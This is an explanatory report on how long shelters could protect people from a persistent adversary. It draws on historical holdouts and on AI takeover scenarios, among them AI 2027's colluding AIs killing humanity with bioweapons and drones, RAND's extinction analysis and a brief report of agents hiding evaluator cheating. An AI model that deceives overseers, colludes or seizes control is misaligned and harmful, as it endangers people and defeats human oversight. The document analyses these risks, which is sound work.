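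The Spokesman-Review's *Last stand at Azovstal* (2022) recounts that about 3,000 Ukrainian fighters also withdrew into the plant, and Russian troops surrounded it. The families were now living in a military target. Ukraine sent in weapons and medicine by helicopter, flying very low across Russian-held territory. The first flight, on 21 March, surprised the Russians. On the second, a few days later, a missile hit one helicopter but failed to explode, according to *Time*. Helicopters landed seven times in all and evacuated 85 badly wounded soldiers. The flights stopped after Russian forces shot down two helicopters in early April.

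On 21 April, President Vladimir Putin cancelled a planned assault on the plant and ordered troops to seal off the area instead, telling his defence minister, "There is no need to climb into these catacombs" (RNZ, 2022). Clark, Barros and Stepanenko concluded in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, April 21* that Russia would try to starve out the defenders because an assault would probably be costly. By late April, adults in one shelter were eating one meal a day, mostly tinned meat mixed with water.

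Besides hunger, the people in the plant faced continued Russian bombing and shelling, and a direct hit brought down the ceiling of the field hospital. The United Nations and the Red Cross evacuated the civilians after Putin agreed to it. In mid-May, after about 80 days, Ukraine's commanders ordered the fighters to surrender, and some 2,500 became prisoners.

The shelters had done much of what their builders intended, and their stocks were reasonable for a stay of several weeks. But the attackers decided how long the siege would last, and they could see that waiting favored them.

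### Did the small groups really last longer?

| Who was hiding | Number of people | How long | Supplies | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokoi | 10 at first, later 1 | Almost 28 years | Wild food and homemade goods | Two local men met him by chance |
| Jonas and Malvina Kadžionis | 2 | 3 years in one bunker | Neighbours | Agents posed as partisans |
| Lithuanian partisans as a whole | About 30,000 in 1945 | 9 years | Farmers and couriers | Defeat, with over 20,000 dead |
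| Partisans in a Ukrainian winter bunker | Often 7 to 9 | About 4 months at a time | Stores laid in each autumn | They left in spring if nobody had found them |
| People at Azovstal | About 3,000 fighters, plus civilians | 80 days | Stores and seven helicopter landings | Evacuation and surrender |

The people who stayed hidden longest were few and used little. But the cases also differ in how many troops the people in hiding faced. Russia had perhaps 12,000 to 20,000 troops around Mariupol, or four to seven for every fighter in the plant. In Lithuania, the Soviets had 60,000 to 70,000 armed men in late 1945, about two for every partisan. By the time the two men met Yokoi, no one had seriously hunted him for years. If the United States had kept thousands of soldiers in the jungle, he would probably not have lasted until 1972, however little he ate.

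The famous survivors are also a misleading sample, because most of the holdouts who died on Guam in 1944 were living off the land too. Staying in a small group and living frugally may have been close to necessary for a very long stay, but it was far from enough.

Helpers made long stays possible but also dangerous. Farmers could feed the people in a bunker for years, but each farmer knew something an interrogator wanted. An official at a Lithuanian research centre puts the number of Soviet informers in Lithuania in 1949 at 20,000. Yokoi had no helpers who could betray him, but also nobody to bring him medicine or reliable news.

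Azovstal offers only limited support for large, well-equipped groups. Its 3,000 fighters held off a much bigger army for weeks, but they were fighting openly and using up ammunition, medicine and food that they could not replace. Their strong position gave them time but no way to stay indefinitely, and it might have helped them much more if a relief force had been on its way.

### Staying hidden or keeping enough to rebuild

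The people and equipment needed for rebuilding also make a refuge harder to hide. Smoke, warmth and footprints were enough to reveal a partisan bunker that held a handful of people and a stove. The 100 people in the earlier power budget would give off about 100 kW of heat even without a farm.

A group would also need more contact with the outside than a hermit. Suppose each trip, delivery or message has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing the site. A hermit who takes that risk once a month has an 11 per cent chance of discovery within ten years, while a group that takes it once a day has a 97 per cent chance. The group could make fewer trips by storing more in advance, but then the builders, drivers and suppliers would know about the site before anyone moved in. The Ukrainian partisans at first led outside workmen to their bunkers blindfolded. When Soviet pressure on civilians grew, they allowed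 only the people who were going to live in a bunker to help build it. Future occupants could dig a room for nine people with spades in about three weeks, but they could not build a nuclear reactor or a cavern for growing crops by themselves.

A larger group could split up, for example into ten groups of ten. Each would be easier to hide and feed, and the discovery of one would not necessarily expose the others. But perhaps only one group would have a surgeon, and only one other would have someone who could repair a generator. To share these skills, the groups would have to communicate, which Yokoi and his companions cut back on and which is how the agents caught Jonas and Malvina Kadžionis. If the groups never met, some might survive but be able to do little else.

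Children make the conflict especially hard to avoid, because a group that means to last for generations must have them. It must also treat the sick. The Ukrainians kept sick men underground until spring, and the Kadžionis family gave up its baby, whose parents did not see him again for years. A few committed adults can accept such rules for a while, but a community that lived by them for decades would lose the people it was hiding to protect.

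A group might put less weight on secrecy if it could defend itself, bargain with the adversary or count on being left alone. The fighters at Azovstal could defend themselves, but only for 80 days.

### How far the comparison holds

In some ways these people had an easier time than a group hiding from a persistent adversary might have, because human pursuers get tired, change their priorities and lose power. The United States stopped hunting Japanese soldiers, and Russia let civilians leave Azovstal after the UN secretary-general flew to Moscow. The Soviet Union was still hunting partisans in the 1960s, but it eventually collapsed. Still, someone who went into hiding in Lithuania in the summer of 1944 would have had to wait more than 45 years for the country to declare its independence again, in March 1990, and Guiga died four years before that. People hiding from an adversary that did not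 age or lose interest might never be able to come out safely.

These people also had help from outside. Farmers fed the partisans, pilots flew to Azovstal, and the Ukrainian government negotiated for the people trapped there. After a catastrophe that had killed or subdued most of humanity, there might be no one outside to help.

In other ways the cases are too pessimistic. Most of the people in them were soldiers or rebels, and their pursuers had strong reasons to spend men and money on finding or defeating them. The partisans attacked Soviet offices and killed officials and collaborators. Azovstal's defenders tied down troops that Russia wanted elsewhere. A group that threatened nobody might attract far less effort. The partisans also hid among farms and villages, where neighbours could notice them and the police could question the neighbours. Soviet agents relied heavily on what such people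 told them, and an adversary without human informers would need another way to get that information.

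## Would an AI that kept control destroy, ignore or tolerate people in shelters?

Nobody knows how an AI that kept control would treat people in shelters, because no AI system has ever controlled a territory or a population. It would depend on the system's goals, how easily it could search for people, and how much of the Earth its industry used. If it hunted survivors, or expanded without regard for them, a shelter would probably only delay their deaths. If it left people alone, most of them would not need a shelter. Shelters would be most useful against an AI that people had partly contained.

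### Beckstead's case against refuges

Beckstead says a refuge is worth building only if three conditions hold: a global catastrophe occurs, the people in the refuge survive its first effects, and they then have some advantage that lets them help civilisation recover when people outside could not do it alone. He puts runaway AI in a class he calls "overkill", along with alien invasion and self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the planet. Hostile forces this powerful "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors", so the second condition fails.

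That is all he says to support the claim about AI, and it concerns what a hostile system could do. He doesn't consider a system that could kill the people in a refuge but has no reason to. In that case, the second condition might hold, but the third would probably fail. If the AI tolerated people in general, many would survive outside, and the refuge would have no special role in any recovery. If it tolerated only people who stayed weak, it would presumably stop a refuge from rebuilding anything.

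Beckstead also leaves totalitarian regimes out of his list of catastrophes, partly because refuges would do little about them. Refuges would also do little about an AI that ruled people without killing them, since waiting underground would not remove it from power.

His test is whether a refuge helps civilisation recover, which is much stricter than whether the people inside live longer. A family that survived two extra years in a bunker would have benefited even if civilisation never recovered.

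### The bunkers in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of an AI killing people in bunkers is half a sentence in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, an American company and its Chinese rival both build AI systems far more capable than people. The two systems secretly make a deal, and in 2029 a joint successor called Consensus-1 replaces them. Most people believe Consensus-1 is on their side.

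For about three months in 2030, Consensus-1 builds factories and solar panels around the places where people live. Then it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers" and sailors on submarines.

The scenario doesn't explain how the drones find the bunkers or get inside. It compares predicting such a system's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and it offers a concrete story in preference to an abstract claim that the AI would find some way to win. The ending therefore illustrates Beckstead's point but adds no evidence for it.

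The scenario's production figures allow a rough estimate of how long a search would take. By the end of 2028, its factories are making a million robots a month. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so if one drone could watch ten square kilometres, watching all of it would take about 15 million drones, or 15 months of production. The search may need far more drones than that, because the Soviet Union put about 25 soldiers on each square kilometre of one Ukrainian forest and still failed to trap the partisans there. At that density, the search would take about 3.7 billion machines. Factories could make that many in about eight years if they started at a million a month and doubled their output every year, which is roughly the scenario's estimate for a self-sufficient robot economy.

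If the doubling happened, a group that would take too many resources to find in the first year might take few to find within ten. The danger to people in hiding would then grow with time, whereas the danger from fallout shrinks. The AI might not need to search at all, because a submarine's crew has to come up for food after about three months and, according to Beckstead, existing government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year's supply.

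The people in the scenario also get no warning. Consensus-1 waits unusually long before attacking, because waiting lets it gather more power. Meanwhile, people enjoy cures for most diseases and a generous basic income, and their trust grows every week. A bunker owner would have no more reason to be inside on the day of the attack than on any other day. Only people who lived in a refuge full-time, as Baum and colleagues recommend, would be sure to be inside.

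### Would the attack succeed so completely?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives one AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, so people should also be much better protected against germs. He also argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters, sensors and ultraviolet lamps in buildings.

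Buterin suggests that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, promptly telling infected people to isolate could cut it by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18. He estimates the combined reduction at perhaps 10 to 20 times, which he considers enough to stop even measles.

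That is true only near the top of his range. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. A tenfold cut would leave 1.2 to 1.8, so the disease would still spread, while an 18-fold cut would bring the number down to 1 or less. The multiplication also works only if nearly everyone has all three protections and none of them makes another less useful. An attacker who released germs in many places at once would depend less on person-to-person spread. Buterin's point about detection is stronger. If instruments were constantly reading the genetic material in the environment, someone would probably notice a new pathogen before it reached almost everyone.

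He admits that these measures don't cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized drones, though he thinks neither could give an AI a sudden and complete victory. He also accepts that a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous. But the defenders would not have to win it, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack with a high chance of at least partly failing.

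All this rests on three preconditions, which Buterin sets out himself:

- Local security forces, whether people or AI systems run them, must not all be puppets of the leading AI.
- The leading AI must be unable to hack and disable everyone's defences at once.
- It must not control information so thoroughly that nobody tries to build defences.

Buterin expects defenders against hacking to gain the advantage eventually, because developers with good AI tools could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. He acknowledges that this is more optimistic than the usual view among cybersecurity specialists. On information, he wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. Kokotajlo objected, in a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, that people in this ending never work out how to make AI loyal to them. The ending also has no independent second-strongest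 AI to install the filters, since the American and Chinese systems have merged. Buterin would prevent such a monopoly by spreading the technology more widely, but people would have to do that before a takeover.

His arguments therefore give more reason to doubt that an AI could take control quickly and completely than to expect people to survive once it had. If an AI had taken control and kept it, at least one of his preconditions would probably have failed. He calls both his arguments and the scenario speculative. The arguments do make a partial failure more plausible, where an attack kills many people and cripples some regions but leaves others defended.

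### How hard is it to kill everyone?

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the three-person team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered. The researchers then tried to disprove this. They considered only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

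They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, which the AI would have to infect or kill some other way.

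The third method was to manufacture greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons could make the planet uninhabitable, and the gases last for hundreds or thousands of years. The team considered this a true extinction threat, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that they were unsure how AI would be instrumental in it.

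Shelters could matter a great deal in the pathogen scenario, because a pandemic might miss a sealed group and the AI would then have to act a second time. To protect people from the greenhouse gases, a shelter would have to support them for centuries.

The team identified four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction: the objective, control of key physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people and avoid detection, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others. A person can easily supply the objective. In 2023 an anonymous user told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it achieved little beyond web searches and posts on Twitter.

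There is real evidence that AI systems can deceive people. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. Those agents also broke into company computer systems, but running power stations and factories would be much harder. No AI system has shown that it can keep its own hardware and power supply going without people. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would also have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before it could cause loss of control.

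The incidents of 2026 support only the early steps towards extinction, and a shelter mostly affects the last step. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), Sienicki and Sienicki describe these steps as a first failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, and a catastrophe from which people cannot recover. They point out that evidence for one step does not establish the rest.

### An AI that attacked too early

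The fourth ability on RAND's list matters most for the length of a stay. RAND expected that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", as quoted in The Sociable. An AI that attacked before robots could run the power stations would therefore lose the infrastructure it needs.

Backup generators at data centres typically have fuel for only a few days. Sites with their own solar panels could last longer, but their chips would gradually fail. If a tenth failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in less than seven years. People sheltering from an AI that couldn't maintain its hardware would face a danger that fades over weeks or years, but they would have no equivalent of the seven-ten rule for estimating how fast. A capable system would presumably wait until it could maintain itself before attacking, as Consensus-1 does.

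*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a 2025 reply to RAND by the Existential Risk Observatory, mainly objects that an AI that could maintain itself would have plenty of time. Conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 per cent of the country's population. An AI that took control in a similar way could cause human extinction later, by any means and over any timespan.

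Even if each hidden group had only a 1 per cent chance a year of being found and destroyed, fewer than 1 per cent of the groups would last five centuries. New groups could replace those lost only if people could multiply and spread unnoticed. The RAND team also warned that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, which might kill the remaining survivors even if the AI did not.

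The Dutch example also shows that a ruler can tolerate most people and still hunt some of them. Most of the Dutch population survived the occupation, but the occupiers and their helpers deported and murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. An AI might likewise leave most people alone but pursue those it classed as a threat. These might well include a group that had gone underground with engineers, weapons and years of supplies.

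### Why being ignored might not be enough

Some forecasters think that an AI would ignore people in remote places. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer on the website AISafety.info, reports this argument from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters debated threats to humanity. They argued that large populations already live in remote and harsh places and would pose no threat to an AI, at least until they began to rebuild civilisation.

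AISafety.info argues that the side effects of the AI's industry could kill people in shelters even if the AI did not set out to kill them. An AI with uncontested control could go on expanding until it ran short of matter and energy. It might cover the land with data centres and power plants, capture the sunlight, or heat the planet beyond what people can bear.

Waste heat shows how quickly this could happen. Nearly all the energy people use, about 20 terawatts, ends up as heat, but the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the sun. Suppose an AI's industry began at today's human scale, drew its power from nuclear fusion or from solar panels in space, and doubled every year. After a little over nine years, it would give off a tenth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun. This would eventually warm the surface by about 6°C, using the standard rule that the heat a body radiates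 rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Three more doublings would bring the warming to about 40°C. The oceans would delay the warming, while melting ice and extra water vapour would probably add to it.

For most of that time, people in a remote valley might notice little. Unlike fallout, which is most dangerous in its first hours, this danger would be smallest at the start and grow faster every year. Its speed depends almost entirely on how quickly the industry doubles. If the industry doubled only every 20 years, as *AI 2027* estimates for the modern human economy, reaching the first 6°C would take about 185 years.

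Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, make a more general argument that doesn't depend on heat. They call AI "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of people could stop it. Such AI would not have to be more intelligent than people in every way, just as a virus can kill a much more complex animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

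People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and surroundings free of poisons, and they can live only within narrow limits of temperature, air pressure and radiation. Machines can already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. A global change that nobody could stop might not be deadly at first, but could eventually cross one of these limits if it continued. Critch and Krueger consider any particular route to extinction unlikely, but argue that the chance of at least one is much higher. For example, if there were seven such limits, each with an independent 15 per cent chance of being crossed, the chance of crossing at least one would be 68 per cent.

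Critch and Krueger compare the world an arbitrary AI of this kind would produce to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable for people. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Earth starts out habitable and developers do not choose an AI's goals at random. Critch and Krueger accept that careful developers could improve the odds but leave open how much care would be enough.

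The process could also be slow and legal. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which nobody sets out to exterminate humanity. Robots gain rights, take over most jobs and eventually outvote people. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and pollution that doesn't affect machines builds up in some regions. The machines kill people who rebel, and most of the others die of hunger or other side effects within a few years of the end of farming.

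In a decline like that, people would have no clear date for entering a shelter. A group with its own underground farm could hold out longer than its neighbours, since heat from the surface takes centuries to travel 100 metres into rock. But it would still need power, spare parts and a way to get rid of its own heat, and mining or construction might eventually reach the shelter.

### Why might an AI leave people alive?

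People who discuss survival on internet forums sometimes argue that killing the last few humans would not be worth the trouble for an AI. Even a very capable AI would have limited time, computing power and equipment, so a quick plan that killed most people might suit its goals better than a slower one that killed everybody. It might never look for a few people who lived in a remote forest, used no electricity and had no valuable resources in the ground beneath them.

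A. Nobody, an anonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a rational AI would remove every risk it could, including the last human survivor, because even one person who can plan and rebuild would pose some risk. But an agent with many goals cannot spend unlimited resources on every tiny risk, and an unfinished search might matter less to it than a rival AI or a shortage of materials. The argument is stronger if searching takes very few resources, because then even a small risk might justify a search.

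The forum argument is also weaker for people in well-equipped shelters than for people with simple tools and no plans to challenge anyone. A refuge equipped to rebuild an industrial society would be easier to find than a camp in the forest, and an AI would have more reason to destroy it.

An AI might also keep people alive because it needed them to run mines, factories and power stations until robots could do all the work. That need would protect people working on the surface better than people hidden in a bunker, and the protection would weaken as robots improved.

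The AI might also place a small value on human life. AISafety.info says people might survive if an AI cared about them "just a little bit", perhaps as part of a deal. That might be enough to keep people alive if the AI's industry were large enough. Feeding 8 billion people takes about one terawatt of food energy, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. The AI would give up more by leaving enough land, air and water in a condition that people could use.

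An AI could value something about humanity without keeping people alive in any ordinary sense. In the scenario *AI 2027*, robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies for study or possible revival. The AI also breeds human-like creatures that sit in imitation offices and approve of everything it does.

Survival would not mean freedom, either. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over civilisation's future and have no realistic way to regain it. They might still survive and even prosper. In that case, people in a shelter would be waiting for a political change that might never come, while those outside had food, medicine and daylight.

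### Four cases

The remaining possibility is that people stop an AI partway. It might hold one region, or survive as copies on machines nobody has found, while governments still function elsewhere. Its attacks would probably come in bursts, such as a blackout or the release of a pathogen, and many of the effects would fade once people repaired the damage. This case is closest to what the planners of the 1960s had in mind, because hospitals, supplies and authorities would still exist outside.

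Two weeks of food and water would cover many power cuts. A year's supply might last until a vaccine was available. In January 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19, and Britain began vaccinating the public that December. A refuge with no time limit would add much less, unless the containment failed.

One case can also turn into another. Consensus-1 tolerates people, expands around them and then hunts the survivors in the same year. A contained AI might escape again. The table therefore describes what each kind of shelter could do while a case lasted. It gives no probabilities, because nobody has observed enough to estimate them.

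| What the AI does | How the danger changes over time | Two-week shelter | One-year shelter | Shelter with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunts survivors | Extreme during the first attack, then a continuing risk of discovery that may grow as searching gets cheaper; it fades if the AI cannot maintain itself | Helps only people who are already inside during the first attack | Delays discovery, and might be enough if the AI's own infrastructure fails | Helps while it stays hidden, but its heat and equipment make it easier to find |
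| Expands regardless of people | Low at first, then rises faster and faster | Almost no help | Little help, because conditions outside are worse at the end of the stay | Might gain years or decades, until its equipment fails or construction reaches it |
| Rules but tolerates people | Low for most people, with a risk of sudden change and of persecution for some | Useful only during disorder at the start | Useful if the takeover interrupts food supplies for months | Gives some independence, but does not restore human control and may attract suspicion |
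| Is contained but not removed | Comes in bursts that fade, with a continuing risk of escape | Helps in short emergencies | Helps in a long blackout or a pandemic | Adds insurance in case containment fails |

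## How would people inside know when to come out?

People in a fallout shelter could tell when to leave by measuring the radiation outside, but no instrument can measure whether an adversary has gone. They would have to rely on signs such as silence or a reassuring message, which could also appear while the adversary was still there. People relying on these signs could come out while the adversary was still waiting, or stay in for years after the danger had ended. Waiting longer makes coming out too early less likely only if the adversary would eventually show itself or leave.

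### How people were to leave a fallout shelter

The federal government supplied stocked shelters with two main kinds of radiation instrument. A survey meter shows the dose rate at its location, and a dosimeter adds up the dose over time. The Office of Civil Defense's 1967 textbook told monitors to take frequent readings in several parts of the shelter and to check the doors and windows. Monitors also kept individual dose records for people who went out on emergency trips, which helped the manager decide who could go out again.

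In its survival plan, the City of St. Paul, Minnesota (1962), said these readings would help decide when people could make emergency trips, when they could leave the shelter, and when they had to leave. They might have to leave if too much radiation was getting in. The textbook treated 10 R/hr inside the shelter, or 75 R within two days, as an emergency.

The manager was supposed to consult the local control centre before deciding on a permanent exit, and to ask it for radiation levels at various distances, because a meter at the door could not measure radiation along the road home. The Office of Civil Defense did not stock radios or other communications equipment, so contact depended on a working telephone line or equipment people had brought. Once radiation had fallen far enough, runners could carry messages on short trips. A manager who could reach nobody used the table of exit limits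 instead.

People would leave in stages. Volunteers would go first, making short trips to fetch water, remove waste, bury the dead and look at the damage. They would take radiation instruments if possible, and if they found more radiation than they expected, they could turn back and try again the next day. Later, people could spend the whole day outside and come back to eat and sleep. The manager would close the shelter when local officials said to.

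In a fictional story in FEMA's current guidance, a fire chief combines the same two kinds of information. About three and a half hours after a nuclear explosion two miles away, her meter shows a few thousandths of a roentgen per hour, far below the 10 R/hr at which her crew would stay inside. The city's operations centre reports that the fallout went north, and her station is south of the explosion. She takes the crew out, and they turn back from the worst-damaged area when their readings approach dangerous levels.

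People who receive no instructions can safely stay where they are in most cases. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) advises them to remain inside beyond the first 24 hours unless there is a threat to life. This works as a default because the radiation keeps falling while they wait.

### Why is there no meter for an adversary?

A survey meter responds to the same gamma rays that injure people, so dangerous fallout cannot give a low reading on a working meter. A meter can break, but a second one is unlikely to break in the same way at the same time. People can also check roughly by eye because, as Greene points out, a dangerous amount of fallout would be hard to miss. He compares fallout to a flashlight that nobody can turn off and whose battery is running down. An adversary, however, can stop its activity and start again.

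An adversary is dangerous because of what it would do if it found people, but those in a shelter can observe only signs of this, such as patrols, drones or radio traffic. It could suspend all of these for a year and remain just as dangerous. Silence would follow if it had been defeated, if it had won and no longer needed to search, or if it was waiting for survivors to come out.

People inside could not be sure from a radio message alone that it was safe to come out. During a civil defence emergency in the 1960s, stations in the Emergency Broadcast System were to keep their normal frequencies but stop using their call letters. The textbook told managers to judge every message by its source, by what else they knew and by its likely effect on the people inside. Its advice was mainly meant to prevent misunderstanding and loss of morale, rather than to detect forged messages. After a loss of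 control, an AI system might run the radio station. Software can already imitate a person's voice from a short recording, so even a familiar voice would be weak evidence. But if people had regained control, they would probably announce it by radio too.

### Onoda and the true messages

Distrusting every message is also dangerous. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, hid on the Philippine island of Lubang until March 1974 because, by his own account, he believed the Second World War was still going on. According to the Taipei Times (2014), his orders in 1944 were never to surrender and to hold firm until reinforcements arrived. Three other soldiers stayed with him at first.

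In October 1945 the men saw a leaflet saying that the war had ended on 15 August. They decided it was false because they had recently been fired on. A few months later, aircraft dropped a surrender order from the Japanese general who had commanded in the Philippines, and the men thought it was forged too. One of the four left in 1949 and surrendered the next year. The others saw this as a betrayal and became more cautious. When aircraft dropped letters and photographs from their families in 1952, they concluded it was a trick.

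Searchers also left newspapers in the jungle. The Taipei Times reports that Onoda read them and dismissed them as propaganda because he believed the United States had installed a puppet government in Tokyo. He took the American planes that flew over during the Vietnam War as proof that his own war was continuing.

Philippine police killed Hiroo Onoda's last companion, Kinshichi Kozuka, in 1972, and Onoda's brother and sister then called to him through loudspeakers on helicopters. h2g2's *No Surrender for Hiroo Ononda* recounts from his memoir that he was sure the voices were real but decided that Japanese intelligence had organised the search to gather information before an invasion. He also believed the newspaper reports of Kozuka's death were doctored, because they did not mention a cloth waistband that Kozuka had worn.

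In February 1974 Norio Suzuki, a young Japanese traveller, found Onoda after searching for four days and told him the war was over. Onoda answered angrily, "For me, the war hasn't ended!" (quoted in Dash, 2015, *Final straggler*). Suzuki came back in March with Yoshimi Taniguchi, the former major who had given Onoda his instructions. Taniguchi read out an order to stop fighting, and Onoda surrendered the next day.

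Onoda may have known more than he admitted. HistoryNet notes that he took a transistor radio in 1965, and that the ghostwriter of his memoir later described the book as carefully crafted rather than candid. The ghostwriter also said that Onoda had known the war was over. His explanations still show how someone can fit almost any true report into a false belief. He assumed the enemy could forge anything, so no leaflet or newspaper could count as evidence against his belief.

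Other people also died because of Onoda's mistake, if it was one. Islanders accuse him and his companions of killing up to 30 civilians. One was Emelio Viaña, a farmer who was having a coffee break with his two sons when the soldiers shot him in 1961.

In practice, Onoda would come out only if his old commander, Taniguchi, visited him. If Taniguchi had died in the war, perhaps nothing would have met that condition. But a less strict condition can be deadly when the enemy really is behind the messages. In Lithuania, Jonas and Malvina Kadžionis trusted a letter from their commander, not knowing that Soviet agents had captured him, and it led them into a trap.

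After years of searching without finding Onoda or Kozuka, Japan and the Philippines also made the mistake of ruling, in 1959, that both men were dead.

### What a quiet year shows

Bayes' rule gives the change in a probability when new evidence arrives. Evidence supports an explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under the alternatives. Suppose the adversary either left before the year began or is still there, and that a year with no adversary would certainly be quiet. If p is the chance people first gave to its having left, and q is the chance that an adversary still present would stay quiet all year, then after one quiet year

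chance it has left = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

The table starts from an even chance that it has left.

| Chance that an adversary still there stays quiet for a year | Chance it has left, after one quiet year | After ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 91 per cent | Almost 100 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 53 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |

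A quiet year is good evidence that a noisy adversary has gone, but it raises the probability that a patient one has gone by only a few percentage points, or not at all.

Even the 74 per cent is probably too high, because it treats each year as a separate test. People would not know how patient their adversary was, and one that had stayed quiet for nine years would very likely stay quiet for a tenth. Suppose they give a 50 per cent chance that it has left, a 25 per cent chance that it is still there and has an even chance of showing itself each year, and a 25 per cent chance that it is still there and will never show itself. After one quiet year, the chance that it has left is 57 per cent. After ten it is almost two-thirds, and it can never go above that, because more quiet years only help rule out an adversary that would eventually show itself.

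A radiation meter gives much better evidence. If a meter is wrong one time in a hundred, whether the radiation is high or low, a single low reading raises the probability of safety from 50 to 99 per cent. A low reading on a second, independent meter raises it to 99.99 per cent.

An adversary might also learn how long the people inside planned to wait. If it captured someone who knew the group would come out after five quiet years, it could stay quiet that long. A rule that only a few people know would be harder to exploit, but those few might die before the others needed it.

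### When does waiting pay?

Waiting is worthwhile only while the danger outside falls faster than the risks of staying add up. For fallout, researchers can calculate when waiting stops being worthwhile. *Determining optimal fallout shelter times following a nuclear detonation* considers people in a poor shelter after a single, low-yield explosion in a city. They should go at once if they can reach an adequate shelter within five minutes, and leave no later than half an hour after the explosion if it is up to 15 minutes away.

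Nobody has the data to do such a calculation for a persistent adversary. The model below is this report's own illustration, and its rates are assumptions chosen to make the comparison easy.

Suppose a shelter has a constant 5 per cent risk each year of failing fatally, and that people who leave at the start have a 50 per cent chance of surviving the exit. Waiting a year improves their overall chance only if it raises their chance of surviving the exit above about 52.6 per cent, because they must first survive the year inside. The table shows the overall chance of getting out alive in three cases. In the first, the chance of dying during the exit halves every year, and in the second, it stays the same. In the third, the chance of surviving the exit falls by a tenth every year, as it might if searching became easier.

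| When people leave | Danger outside falls | Danger stays constant | Danger rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| After 1 year | 71 per cent | 48 per cent | 43 per cent |
| After 3 years | 81 per cent | 43 per cent | 31 per cent |
| After 10 years | 61 per cent | 30 per cent | 11 per cent |

If the danger outside falls over time, the best time to leave is after about three years. By then it is fairly safe outside, and staying longer mostly gives the shelter more time to fail. If the danger stays constant or rises, people who intend to leave should go immediately. They could instead choose never to leave, but the shelter would then be a permanent home rather than a place to wait until it is safer outside.

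People inside may not know whether the danger is fallout, which decays, or an adversary that stays. A group that wrongly expects the danger to fall loses a little of its chance of escape every year while believing that it is being careful.

### How long might the threat last?

A danger can also end suddenly, for instance if people elsewhere shut the adversary down. If this happens at a constant rate of 5 per cent a year, the chance that it happens within t years is 1 − e^(−0.05t), which is about 0.2 per cent for two weeks, 5 per cent for one year and 39 per cent for ten years. The average wait is 20 years. Because the rate is constant, people who have already waited ten years would still wait another 20 on average, whereas most of the danger from fallout has passed after ten days.

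The shelter must also last that long. If the threat ends at a rate a and the shelter fails at a rate b, the chance that the threat ends first, within t years, is

a ÷ (a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)t))

If the shelter has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year and the threat has the same chance of ending, the people inside have about a 32 per cent chance of outlasting the threat during a ten-year stay. Storing more food cannot raise that chance above 50 per cent, because at any moment the shelter is as likely to fail as the threat is to end.

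Finally, the threat might never end. The last column below gives that possibility a 30 per cent chance and otherwise uses the same rates.

| Longest possible stay | Threat ends, if the shelter cannot fail | Threat ends before the shelter fails | The same, with a 30 per cent chance that the threat never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.2 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| One year | 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 3 per cent |
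| Ten years | 39 per cent | 32 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 50 years | 92 per cent | Just under 50 per cent | Just under 35 per cent |
| No limit | 100 per cent | 50 per cent | 35 per cent |

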